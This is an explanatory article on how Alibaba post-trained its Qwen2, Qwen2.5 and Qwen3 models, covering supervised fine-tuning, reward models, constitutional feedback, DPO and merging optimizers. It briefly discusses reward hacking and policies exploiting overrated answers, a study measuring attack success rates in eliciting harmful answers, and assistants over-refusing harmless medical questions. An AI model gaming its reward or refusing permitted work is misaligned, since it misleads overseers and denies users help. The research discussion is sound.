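# How Alibaba post-trained Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and what their reward models were asked to judge

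## Post-training, reward models and the three Qwen generations

Qwen is a family of large language models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During pre-training, the network processes trillions of tokens and learns to predict which one comes next. Post-training is all the training after that, meant to turn the model into a useful and acceptable assistant.

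Alibaba's Qwen team described how it post-trained three successive generations of models in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, July 2024), the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (December 2024) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025). In each generation, the team scored candidate answers and trained the model towards those that scored well. Some of the scoring standards are easy to check, such as whether a calculation is correct or an answer keeps to a word limit. Others, such as whether an answer is harmful or biased, require moral or political judgement. Truthfulness is somewhere in between, because people can check some statements but can only argue about others. The team names many of these standards but does not publish how much each one counts towards the score.

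### Base models and supervised fine-tuning

Pre-training produces a base model. Given the start of a text, it continues in a plausible way, and a plausible continuation isn't always an answer. A base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" may well go on with "What is the capital of Spain?", because quizzes and exercise sheets look like that. The same goes for truth and harm. Next-token prediction rewards a popular myth as much as a fact if the myth is what usually comes next, and it contains no reason to decline a dangerous request. Yang and colleagues describe their base models as "pre-trained but unaligned to human preferences". (The line is a little blurred in practice: they had already mixed some instruction data into pre-training, so a Qwen base model is not a pure predictor of found text.)

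The effect of post-training on Qwen2-72B's scores varied by test. Yang and colleagues report that the base version scored 84.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, while the assistant version scored 82.3. Scores rose from 51.1 to 69.0 on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and from 64.6 to 86.0 on the programming test HumanEval. The comparison is rough, since the prompts may have differed between the two rounds of testing, but it fits the common view that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training and that post-training mainly affects how it uses that knowledge.

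Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good example answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. The mechanics are those of pre-training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen text. For a prompt x and an example answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the example, given the prompt and the answer so far. Qwen2's SFT used more than 500,000 examples, and Qwen2.5's more than a million.

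Training a model to imitate good answers doesn't show it which answers would be worse, or by how much. This matters for teaching values. An answer with an invented citation is much worse than one with a missing comma, but the model can't learn this from the data because both are absent from it. Good answers are also expensive, because somebody has to write or at least check them.

### Preference pairs, the policy and the reward model

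A preference pair supplies the missing comparison with one prompt and two answers, one of them marked as better. Yang and colleagues write the better answer as y⁺ and the worse as y⁻. Comparing two answers is usually easier than writing a good one, and someone who could not write a decent sonnet can often tell which of two is better. Pairs can also be marked without a person. For mathematics problems, the Qwen2 team paired solutions that reached the right result with solutions that did not.

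At this stage, researchers call the model being trained the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the actions are answers. The policy gives each possible answer a probability, and training moves probability from worse answers to better ones.

One way to do that is to train the policy directly on the pairs, as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does. The other is to use a reward model, a second neural network that is typically a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. It learns from preference pairs to give the better answer the higher number. It is useful because it can then score any answer to any prompt, including answers that no person has ranked, but its scores for unfamiliar kinds of answers are extrapolations and can be wrong.

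The usual way to train a reward model relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that A would win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%.

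Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A in the example, the loss is 0.31 and the scores hardly need to move. If the rater picked B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards and eventually past each other. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and it can't be meaningfully compared with a 2.0 from another reward model.

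It is unknown whether Alibaba trained its reward models this way. The post-training sections of the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* do not state the loss, and the *Qwen2 Technical Report* does not explain how the reward model was trained. The Qwen3 team writes that it trained its reward model on human preference data and that the model gives each answer a single numerical score. A Bradley–Terry loss would fit that description, but so would other losses.

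The single number is what makes the question of weights hard. Suppose that answer A is accurate and dull, while answer B contains an error and reads better. Suppose also, to keep things simple, that the score is a weighted sum of accuracy and style, with weights w₁ and w₂, and that A leads by one point on accuracy while B leads by two on style. Then

r(A) − r(B) = w₁ − 2w₂

and A scores higher only if accuracy weighs more than twice as much as style. A rater's choice of A conveys that inequality and nothing else. After many thousands of pairs the network has settled on some exchange rate between accuracy and style, possibly without anyone at the company having picked it. A real reward model is not a weighted sum, and its exchange rate may differ between a medical question and a request for a poem. "The weight of harmlessness" may not even be one number.

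The Qwen2.5 team named six criteria for its reward model, including truthfulness, harmlessness and debiasing, but these need not carry equal weight. If both answers to a prompt are harmless, raters can't use harmlessness to choose between them. A criterion on which the paired answers rarely differ will therefore have little effect on the reward model, however prominent it is in the raters' instructions. So the reward model also depends on the choice of prompts and the variety of the answers.

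### Where the reward comes from, and when

A rule-based reward is a score that a program computes without a reward model, for example by running code against unit tests, comparing a math answer with the known solution, or counting words. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that well-designed rules are highly precise and prevent reward hacking, in which a policy learns to get high scores without doing the task well.

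A learned reward is the output of a reward model. It can be used for writing for which no test exists, such as a letter of condolence or an explanation of a religious dispute, but it reproduces the errors and preferences of the people or models that labeled the reward model's training pairs.

No program can check whether an answer is harmless or unbiased, except by crude means such as a list of forbidden words. Developers have to teach those standards through learned rewards, other judgements by models, or their choice of training examples and preference pairs. A recipe that relies more on rules therefore leaves fewer opportunities to teach them, unless the developer compensates elsewhere. Truthfulness can be taught both ways, because a program can compare a date with a reference but can't assess a claim about why a war began.

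Developers also have to decide when to score answers. In offline training, the policy learns from pairs the team prepared in advance. The team can inspect and correct these pairs before training starts, but the answers in them may be unlike anything the policy would now write.

In online training, the current policy writes new answers, a reward model or a program scores them immediately, and the scores determine the next update. Training therefore addresses the mistakes the policy actually makes. But the policy also gets many chances to find answers that the reward model overrates, and no person checks each score.

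### The three recipes and what came after

Alibaba post-trained both Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 first by imitation, then with offline preference training, and finally with online training against a reward model. In Qwen2's online stage, the team used the reward model to pick the best and worst of several fresh answers and ran DPO on that pair. For Qwen2.5, it switched to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average.

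Qwen3's post-training looks quite different. It first uses problems with checkable answers to teach the model to write out long reasoning before it replies. A stage named thinking-mode fusion then teaches the model to answer without that reasoning as well. The last stage, General RL, applies reinforcement learning to more than 20 everyday tasks, each with its own scoring criteria.

| Generation | Report | Flagship | Pre-training text | Post-training of the flagship, in order |
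|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | July 2024 | Qwen2-72B | 7 trillion tokens | SFT; offline DPO; online DPO with a reward model |
| Qwen2.5 | December 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 18 trillion tokens | SFT; offline DPO; online GRPO with a reward model |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 36 trillion tokens | SFT on long reasoning; GRPO on checkable problems; thinking-mode fusion (more SFT); General RL with rule-based and learned rewards |

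The numbers in the model names are parameter counts in billions, where parameters are the adjustable values inside the network. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. The team used the four stages only for its largest Qwen3 models. Six smaller ones learned mostly by distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the outputs or word probabilities of a large one. Any standards the large models learned from the rewards therefore passed to the small ones indirectly.

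Alibaba has released several generations since, but has explained them less consistently. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Max* (2025) presented a larger model that September, but Alibaba kept its weights (the trained parameters) and training methods private, according to *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max*. For Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, graders looked for evidence of how Alibaba acquires its data. The most relevant document they found was still the Qwen3 report, and they gave that item a score of zero.

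The later *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (April 2026) describes at some length three post-training stages for the text-generating part of a speech-and-vision model. The last stage rewards good behaviour in long conversations, where earlier versions had slipped into the wrong language, lost their persona or followed instructions less well. The report gives no list of reward criteria comparable to Qwen2.5's.

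A single reward system graded every output of Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba (2026) announced in August. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes how the system ran code, compared text and images with written rubrics, and used AI agents to inspect results. One system still judges outputs by many standards, so the question of how much each one counts applies to the newer models too.

Alibaba launched its current flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 with closed weights, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). In early December it released the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

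## Qwen2: training data and constitutional feedback

The Qwen2 team post-trained its models on demonstrations, which are instructions with one good answer each, and on preference pairs. The team wanted "minimal human annotation", so people ranked answers for part of the data, while language models and programs produced much of the rest. The more than 500,000 demonstrations covered instruction following, coding, mathematics, logical reasoning, role-playing, multilingual use and safety, and the team trained the model on them twice. The team doesn't break the data down by skill or give the total number of preference pairs, so we don't know how much of the data concerned safety.

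### Collecting instructions and ranking answers

The team started with a large collection of instructions and sorted them with InsTag, a tool that labels each instruction with the intentions behind it. Lu, Yuan and colleagues built InsTag at Alibaba's research academy (*#InsTag*, 2023). They asked ChatGPT to tag requests from public training datasets, with no fixed list of categories, and to explain each tag.

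ChatGPT was free to choose its own tags and produced more than 100,000 different ones, many of them variants such as "information request" and "request for information". The researchers dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. Removing differences in capitalization, punctuation and word endings cut the number to 7,157, and grouping tags with nearly the same meaning cut it to 6,587. They also merged tags that almost always appeared together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem".

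Lu and colleagues use the tags to measure a dataset's diversity, defined as the share of all known tags it covers, and its complexity, defined as the average number of tags per instruction. To select a small training set, they sorted about 306,000 samples by number of tags and went down the list, taking a sample only if it added a tag not yet covered in that pass. After each pass they cleared the list of covered tags and started again, until they had 6,000 samples. These averaged 16.6 tags each, compared with 4.5 in the whole pool. A 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model trained on the 6,000 samples scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades out of ten. Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on 125,000 samples, scored 6.39.

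The Qwen2 team corrected its extracted tags by hand and then selected instructions for tag diversity, richness of meaning, complexity and completeness of intent. It doesn't explain how it combined these criteria. A preference for complexity suits coding and planning tasks, but a dangerous or politically loaded request is often a single short question, which would get few tags. MT-Bench's eight categories, which range from writing to mathematics, don't test for harm, so the success of the 6,000 samples on MT-Bench doesn't show that this kind of selection is good for teaching harmlessness.

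Qwen models then made the instructions harder by adding constraints. To give an invented example, "Write a poem about autumn" might become a request for a four-line poem that names no color. The added constraints create more ways for an answer to fail, mostly by not following instructions.

Next, Qwen models of several sizes answered each instruction, and annotators ranked the answers. The top answer could serve as a demonstration, and any two ranked answers could form a preference pair. The team says the best answer had to meet "established criteria" but doesn't name them. This is the only step where the team describes people judging answers, so if annotators weighed truth against politeness, or helpfulness against harm, they did so here.

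### Automatic checks and borrowed literature

The team used automatic methods to produce answers that demand expertise or patience. For mathematics it used rejection sampling, in which a model writes several solutions to each problem. The team keeps the solutions that reach the right result and that a model also rates as reasonable. The second check is useful because a solution with bad reasoning can still reach the right number if two mistakes cancel out.

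For programming tasks, models wrote both the solutions and the tests, and the team ran the solutions against the tests. A faulty test can reject a good program. The same method works for instructions with a measurable constraint. If the user wants at most 100 words, a model writes a short Python function that checks an answer's word count. The function doesn't check whether the answer is correct, so a 90-word answer passes even if it is entirely wrong.

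Creative writing has no such test, and few annotators write well enough to supply good examples, so the team collected literary works from the public domain and had models write instructions that each work would answer. For role-play, it took character profiles from sources such as Wikipedia and had models write both the instructions and the replies. The team mentions only demonstrations here, with no worse answers for contrast. A model that imitates an old novel learns its prose and perhaps some of its attitudes, and the team does not describe any step for separating the two.

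### From a principle to a preference pair

None of these automatic methods checks whether an answer is harmful or biased. To address this, the team compiled what it calls a constitution dataset, which lists principles to follow and to avoid in matters "such as safety and values". It then instructed language models to write some answers that followed the principles and others that did not. Yang and colleagues write that the answers served as "a reference for demonstration and preference data". This most naturally means that the answers themselves became training data, though annotators could have used them only as a guide.

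As an invented example, suppose one principle is that an assistant should not belittle people for what they can't do. The prompt comes from a 45-year-old user who never learned to swim and asks whether it is too late.

- A model with the instruction to keep the principle writes: "It isn't too late. Many pools run beginners' classes for adults."
- A model with the instruction to break it writes: "Most children manage this by seven, so it's a little embarrassing. Still, many pools run beginners' classes for adults."
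- The kind answer becomes a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning.
- The two answers together become a preference pair, with the kind one as y⁺ and the belittling one as y⁻.

Nobody has to compare the answers, because the label follows from the instruction. An assistant that is already fairly polite will seldom belittle a user, so two of its ordinary answers will seldom differ on this principle. Constitutional feedback produces pairs that do differ, but the label is wrong or meaningless whenever a model ignores its instruction and writes a kind answer both times.

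### How Anthropic's Constitutional AI works

The Qwen2 team cites Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, for the idea. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They began with an assistant they had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests.

In the first phase, the assistant revises its own harmful replies. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. Bai and colleagues prompt it to identify what is harmful or illegal in that reply, and it answers that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. They then prompt it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new version advises against hacking. They ran four such rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at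 random each time, and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions together with ordinary helpful answers. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and leaving them out made little difference for large models.

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one. That judge receives the conversation, both answers and one principle, again from a list of 16. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for the two answers are rescaled to add up to 100%, so if it gives answer A 0.6 and answer B 0.2, the label is 75% for A. The researchers mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model on them and used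 it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm.

The Qwen2 team describes no critique, no revision and no model that compares two answers under a principle. Its account is closer to *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), a method developed at Meta and two Californian universities. The RLCD researchers gave a model the same prompt twice, once with a short note calling for a harmless answer and once with a note calling for a harmful one. They labeled the answer written under the harmless note as better without further checks. They reasoned that two ordinary answers to a nasty prompt are often equally bad, so a model's choice between them is close to a guess. Answers written under opposite notes usually differ more clearly, though the reward model is then trained on fewer close cases.

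| | Constitutional AI | RLCD, for harmlessness | Qwen2's constitutional feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for revision and 16 for comparison, published | 16 pairs of opposed phrases, modeled on Anthropic's principles | Principles to follow and to avoid, unpublished |
| Demonstrations | The assistant's revised answers | None | Answers written to keep the principles |
| Worse answer in a pair | The less harmless of two ordinary answers, according to a model | Written under a note calling for harm | Written to break the principles |
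| Source of the label | A model's choice under one principle | The note | Apparently the instruction |
| Amount | 182,831 comparisons on harm | Prompts from about 40,000 conversations | Unpublished |

### What Alibaba left out

Yang and colleagues don't publish the text of the principles or say who wrote them, how many there are, or what share of the data was generated using them. They also don't name the models that generated the answers or mention anyone checking the results.

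The missing text of the principles matters most, because "safety and values" could cover weapons, insults, medical advice, criticism of a government, or all of these. With Anthropic's list, a reader can at least connect a stated aim with a behavior. Under one principle that Yang, Klein and colleagues reprint, the judge should avoid answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", so if the trained assistant lectures its users, its makers didn't ask for that. With Qwen2, nobody outside the company can tell whether a refusal comes from a written principle, the annotators' rankings or pre-training.

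Who wrote the principles matters because a list by the research team, one by company lawyers and one derived from regulations would probably differ, above all on politics. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their own principles ad hoc for research, and wanted a wider group of people to work on later versions.

Bai and colleagues found that using more principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores, although they expected it to make the answers more varied.

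The team's description would fit constitutional answers making up 1% of the demonstrations (about 5,000) or 10% (about 50,000). Knowing the true share would rule out some guesses about the weight of harmlessness in the finished model, though it wouldn't measure that weight. Alibaba's safety tests of the released models can't replace this figure, because they measure the effect of the whole training recipe.

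### Learning the style instead of the principle

Pairs written to order have a weakness: the two answers may differ in more than the principle. Suppose the model in the swimming example also becomes curt whenever it has to break a rule. Every worse answer in the data then both belittles the user and sounds curt. Suppose too that the reward model's score is a weighted sum of respect for the user, with weight w₁, and pleasant style, with weight w₂, and that the better answer always leads by one point on each. Then

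r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) = w₁ + w₂

and the pairs determine only the sum. A reward model with all its weight on style predicts every label as well as one with all its weight on respect. It would then give a high score to "Don't worry, not everyone can be as quick as a seven-year-old", which breaks the principle in a friendly voice. DPO has the same problem.

Researchers call this shortcut learning, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes it formally. It also occurs with pairs that weren't written to order. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and other model judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, and linked such biases to quirks in the training data. Anthropic's assistant also picked up a verbal habit after too much reinforcement learning, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to all sorts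 of hostile prompts.

Yang, Klein and colleagues recognized this danger and recommend wording the two notes as similarly as possible, so that the answers differ only in the intended respect. Their results were still mixed. They tested their reward models on 2,000 pairs for which people had already chosen the better answer. On harmlessness, the models agreed with people in 52.4% of cases when a 7-billion-parameter model had written the training pairs, and in 55.9% when a 30-billion-parameter model had, compared with 50% expected by chance. Yet human raters judged the assistants trained with these reward models less harmful than assistants trained on AI-labeled comparisons, clearly at the smaller size and slightly at the larger. The pairs were therefore useful for training, even though the reward models had not learned to choose as people do. A style shortcut, weak models or errors in the human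 labels could explain the low agreement.

At Google, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, compared sources of training pairs on tasks unrelated to harm. One small reward model predicted people's choices between summaries 80.5% of the time after training on human labels, 73.8% after training on pairs written to order, and 71.5% after training on AI-labeled pairs. Their analysis explains why writing to order is a compromise. It avoids most labeling errors, but the answers are not ones the model would normally give. Setting label frequencies aside, training on such pairs is like training on natural pairs while counting each one with the weight

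β = [π(y⁺ | x, I₊) · π(y⁻ | x, I₋)] / [π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x)]

where I₊ and I₋ are the instructions for the better and the worse answer. If a model would give the belittling answer once in 10,000 tries by itself and once in 10 on instruction, while the kind answer is equally likely either way, β is 1,000. The pair then counts a thousand times as much as it would in natural data.

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) sampled 64 natural answers to each prompt and paired the best with the worst, as ranked by a previously trained preference model. Adding these pairs to human data improved reward models more than adding pairs that a model had been instructed to write. Qwen2's online stage picks its pairs in much the same way. This may have repaired some of the damage, provided its reward model hadn't learned the same shortcut. But a violation that occurs once in 10,000 answers will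 rarely appear in a sample of 64.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest test on safety in *More is Less*. They trained six models, including Qwen2-7B, with DPO on pairs of answers to 10,000 safety-related prompts, then tried to get harmful answers out of each model. For Qwen2-7B, 27% of the attacks succeeded when it had written both answers in each pair and a reward model had picked the best and worst, compared with 66% when OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the better answers and Qwen2-7B the worse ones. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the others almost perfectly, and the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps, as one would expect if the model had found an easy cue. In a similar setup, evening out length, format or relevance brought no real improvement, so any cue must be subtler than those.

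The experiment doesn't settle the matter for Qwen2's constitutional pairs, because it mixed answers from different models and the worse answers weren't deliberately written to be worse. Bad labels may instead account for much of the gap on Qwen2-7B. Wang and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o's answer was the better one, so some pairs may have contained no lesson about safety. When a reward model chose both answers from a pool written by eleven models, the success rate on Qwen2-7B was 30%, close to the 27% for the model's own answers. On Llama-2-7B, a Meta model, the pool still did considerably worse than the model's own answers, at 25% against 10%.

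Automatically built pairs sometimes have wrong labels. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) includes a pair in which the answer labeled worse was factually correct and differed from the other only in style. Its proposed method reverses the label.

Developers can also make the two answers harder to tell apart by style. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) had a model alter the question slightly and write a good answer to the altered version. That answer then served as the bad answer to the original question. Both answers are equally polished, but a model can't learn much about harm from an answer that merely misses the point. Shen and colleagues had a model make an existing answer worse in specified ways, which for the swimmer would mean adding one belittling clause to the kind reply. A developer can then test the finished pairs, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) did by training two classifiers to pick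 the better answer from style alone. Neither exceeded 65% accuracy. The same test would show whether style identifies the better answer in Qwen2's constitutional pairs, but Alibaba has not published them.

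## Qwen2: preference training with a reward model

After supervised fine-tuning, the Qwen2 team used DPO, first offline and then online, to train all its assistants, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from an aim that reinforcement learning from preferences already had. The policy should earn a high reward without moving far from the model it started as. In symbols, training should maximize

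E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers.
- π is the policy, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to the whole answer y.
- π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they drift apart.
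- β is a positive number that sets the price of drifting.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and raises them for answers with high rewards. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because that would mean scoring every possible answer. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

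r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse answers. The policy also serves as a reward model. Its implicit score for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the reference model's.

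For example, take β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, and two answers of 100 tokens each. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then makes every token of the better answer 5% more likely and every token of the worse answer 5% less likely. The better answer as a whole is now about 130 times more likely than before, and the worse one about 170 times less likely. The implicit scores become 0.1 × 100 × log 1.05 = 0.49 and 0.1 × 100 × log 0.95 = −0.51. The difference is 1.00, the probability of the right order is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With β = 0.5, the same changes would have cut the loss to 0.007, and further training on this pair would barely change the policy, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

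Training weights each pair's effect on the policy by the probability that the implicit scores still give to the wrong order. In the example, this probability falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for preference training. Qwen2-72B is twelve times the size of the largest model tested, so these results are stronger evidence for the method than for its effect on Qwen2.

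### Best against worst

In the offline stage, each pair in the dataset is already labelled with the better answer, so the reward model isn't used. In the online stage, the current policy generates several answers to a prompt and the reward model ranks them. The top answer becomes y⁺ and the bottom one y⁻, and the policy trains on such pairs with DPO before it generates the next set. The "Qwen2 Technical Report" doesn't specify the number of answers per prompt, the number of rounds, the value of β or whether the reference model was replaced between rounds.

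The reward model affects the policy only through this choice of two answers. The DPO loss does not include their reward scores, so a difference of 0.1 points produces the same training signal as a difference of 10. Answers that scored between the two are not used.

This changes what a criterion's weight means. In a hypothetical example, the policy writes five answers to a question about immigration. Each answer's reward is its quality, minus a penalty w if it is biased. Answers A, B, C and D are unbiased, with quality 3, 2, 1 and 0. Answer E has the highest quality, 3.5, but is biased.

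| Penalty for bias (w) | Score of E | Training pair | Effect on the biased answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3 | E over D | More likely |
| 1 | 2.5 | A over D | No direct effect |
| 3 | 0.5 | A over D | No direct effect |
| 5 | −1.5 | A over E | Less likely |
| 50 | −46.5 | A over E | Less likely, by the same push |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 doesn't change the pair, and neither does raising it from 5 to 50. If the penalty is too small, the policy learns to imitate the biased answer. The threshold varies between prompts, so a heavier penalty would still change more pairs overall. But a criterion's influence depends on how often it decides which answer ranks first or last, and we couldn't work that out from the reward model's exact weights without also having the answers it ranked.

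Harmlessness will often play no part in which answers are chosen as best and worst, because a small sample seldom contains a rare violation. If one answer in 100 is harmful, only about 8% of sets of eight will include a harmful answer. When all eight are harmless and correct, the best and worst may differ in little more than style, and DPO will train on that difference as strongly as on any other.

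Yang and colleagues also give no labelling criteria for the Qwen2 reward model, so we don't know what it was supposed to reward. They write that post-training makes Qwen2 "helpful, honest, and harmless", but that is their aim for the whole process.

Later research supports choosing the best answer more clearly than it supports rejecting the worst. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), DPO has no explicit signal to make high-reward answers more likely if the pairs contain none. Picking the best of several samples helps to supply such answers, but only as good as the policy can already write. If all its answers to a loaded question are slanted, the policy may be trained to imitate the least slanted one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that better chosen answers improved the results, but that the rejected answer worked best at about two standard deviations below the average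 reward. Its recipe pairs the best of all samples with the worst of only five. Qwen2's recipe is nearly the same if its policy wrote only a handful of answers per prompt.

Repeating the rounds also risks losing earlier gains if some preference labels are wrong. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reward model scoring the policy's fresh answers for each new round. They swapped the better and worse answers in some pairs. With no swaps, the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model rose from 58.2% to 62.0% and then 63.9%. With 10% of the pairs swapped, it rose from 56.8% to 61.5%, then fell to 59.7%. On prompts from a different dataset, it fell from 57.4% to 51.1% in the last round, wiping out the earlier gains. Random swaps are probably a lenient test, because the errors of a reward model that consistently overrates one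 style don't average out.

### The alignment tax

The Qwen2 team was worried about another side effect, the alignment tax, which Yang and colleagues define as the performance a model loses when its output is aligned with human preferences. For instance, a model might become more pleasant to talk to but worse at programming, or start to mix languages within an answer.

The term doesn't cover every trade-off in post-training. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) uses it for the forgetting of abilities learned in pre-training, and treats conflicts between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as a separate problem. For example, an assistant may refuse too many harmless medical questions without having lost any medical knowledge.

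DPO's β parameter already limits forgetting, but crudely. In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024), Lu, Yu and colleagues from the Qwen team found that a higher β protected benchmark scores but lowered chat quality scores, while a low β damaged basic abilities. They also tried merging, which combines the parameters of two models into one. Merging the SFT model with the finished DPO model recovered some abilities but often gave up much of the gain in chat quality. Their solution was to merge a little at every training step.

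### How the Online Merging Optimizer works

An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into changes to the parameters. The Online Merging Optimizer adds a merging step to Adam, a standard one. In the version called OnDARE, it works as follows:

1. Before preference training, subtract the base model's parameters from the SFT model's: τ = θ_SFT − θ_base. For each parameter, τ records how far and in which direction supervised fine-tuning moved it.
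2. At each training step, let Adam compute the usual update Δ from the DPO loss.
3. Thin out both Δ and τ at random. Each entry survives with probability p and otherwise becomes zero for this step. Call the results F(Δ) and F(τ).
4. Add a weighted mix of the two to the current parameters:

θ_new = θ_old + (1 − α) · F(Δ) + α · F(τ)

The optimizer drops changes to parameters but never deletes the parameters themselves. If both of a parameter's entries become zero, the parameter keeps its current value and may change at the next step. Training remained stable even when the optimizer dropped 99.95% of the changes at each step.

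A second version, OnTIES, keeps the largest entries instead of random ones. It adds the remaining entries for a parameter if their signs agree and keeps only the larger if they conflict. Lu and colleagues first tried to merge at each step everything the policy had learned so far, but found this unstable, so both versions merge only the newest update.

Lu and colleagues report the best benchmark average for their smallest model at a tiny weight, α = 5 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose supervised fine-tuning raised a parameter by 0.002 and the DPO update would lower it by 0.000001. If both entries survive, the merging step pulls the parameter up by 0.000000001, a thousandth of the update. Even over 1,000 steps, these pulls add up to at most 0.05% of τ. It is a little puzzling that this has any visible effect, and the paper doesn't explain it.

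The method is meant to preserve everything the model learned in supervised fine-tuning, because τ doesn't separate one skill from another. Qwen2's demonstrations included safety examples, so in principle the method protects learned refusals as well as mathematical skill. It does not protect standards that the model learned only from preference pairs.

### Results on Qwen and Llama models

Lu and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B and two models from the previous Qwen generation on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset ranked by GPT-4. They used pairs prepared in advance, so the experiments resemble Qwen2's offline stage rather than its online rounds.

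Each cell below gives the average score over seven categories of benchmarks, the MT-Bench score out of ten, and the win rate in percent, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, another chat test with a GPT-4 judge.

| Method | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 41.8 / 4.37 / 3.99 | 57.3 / 6.97 / 10.71 | 57.7 / 7.97 / 22.92 |
| DPO with AdamW, a standard optimizer | 41.8 / 4.59 / 4.79 | 58.4 / 7.18 / 11.66 | 58.0 / 8.04 / 24.10 |
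| DPO with a tuned β | 42.2 / 4.59 / 4.81 | 58.5 / 6.95 / 11.74 | 59.0 / 8.12 / 23.08 |
| One merge after DPO (DARE) | 42.0 / 4.68 / 4.07 | 58.6 / 7.05 / 10.07 | 58.5 / 8.18 / 24.28 |
| Dropping changes without merging (ChildTuning) | 42.1 / 4.62 / 4.75 | 58.3 / 7.07 / 11.55 | 58.2 / 8.18 / 25.05 |
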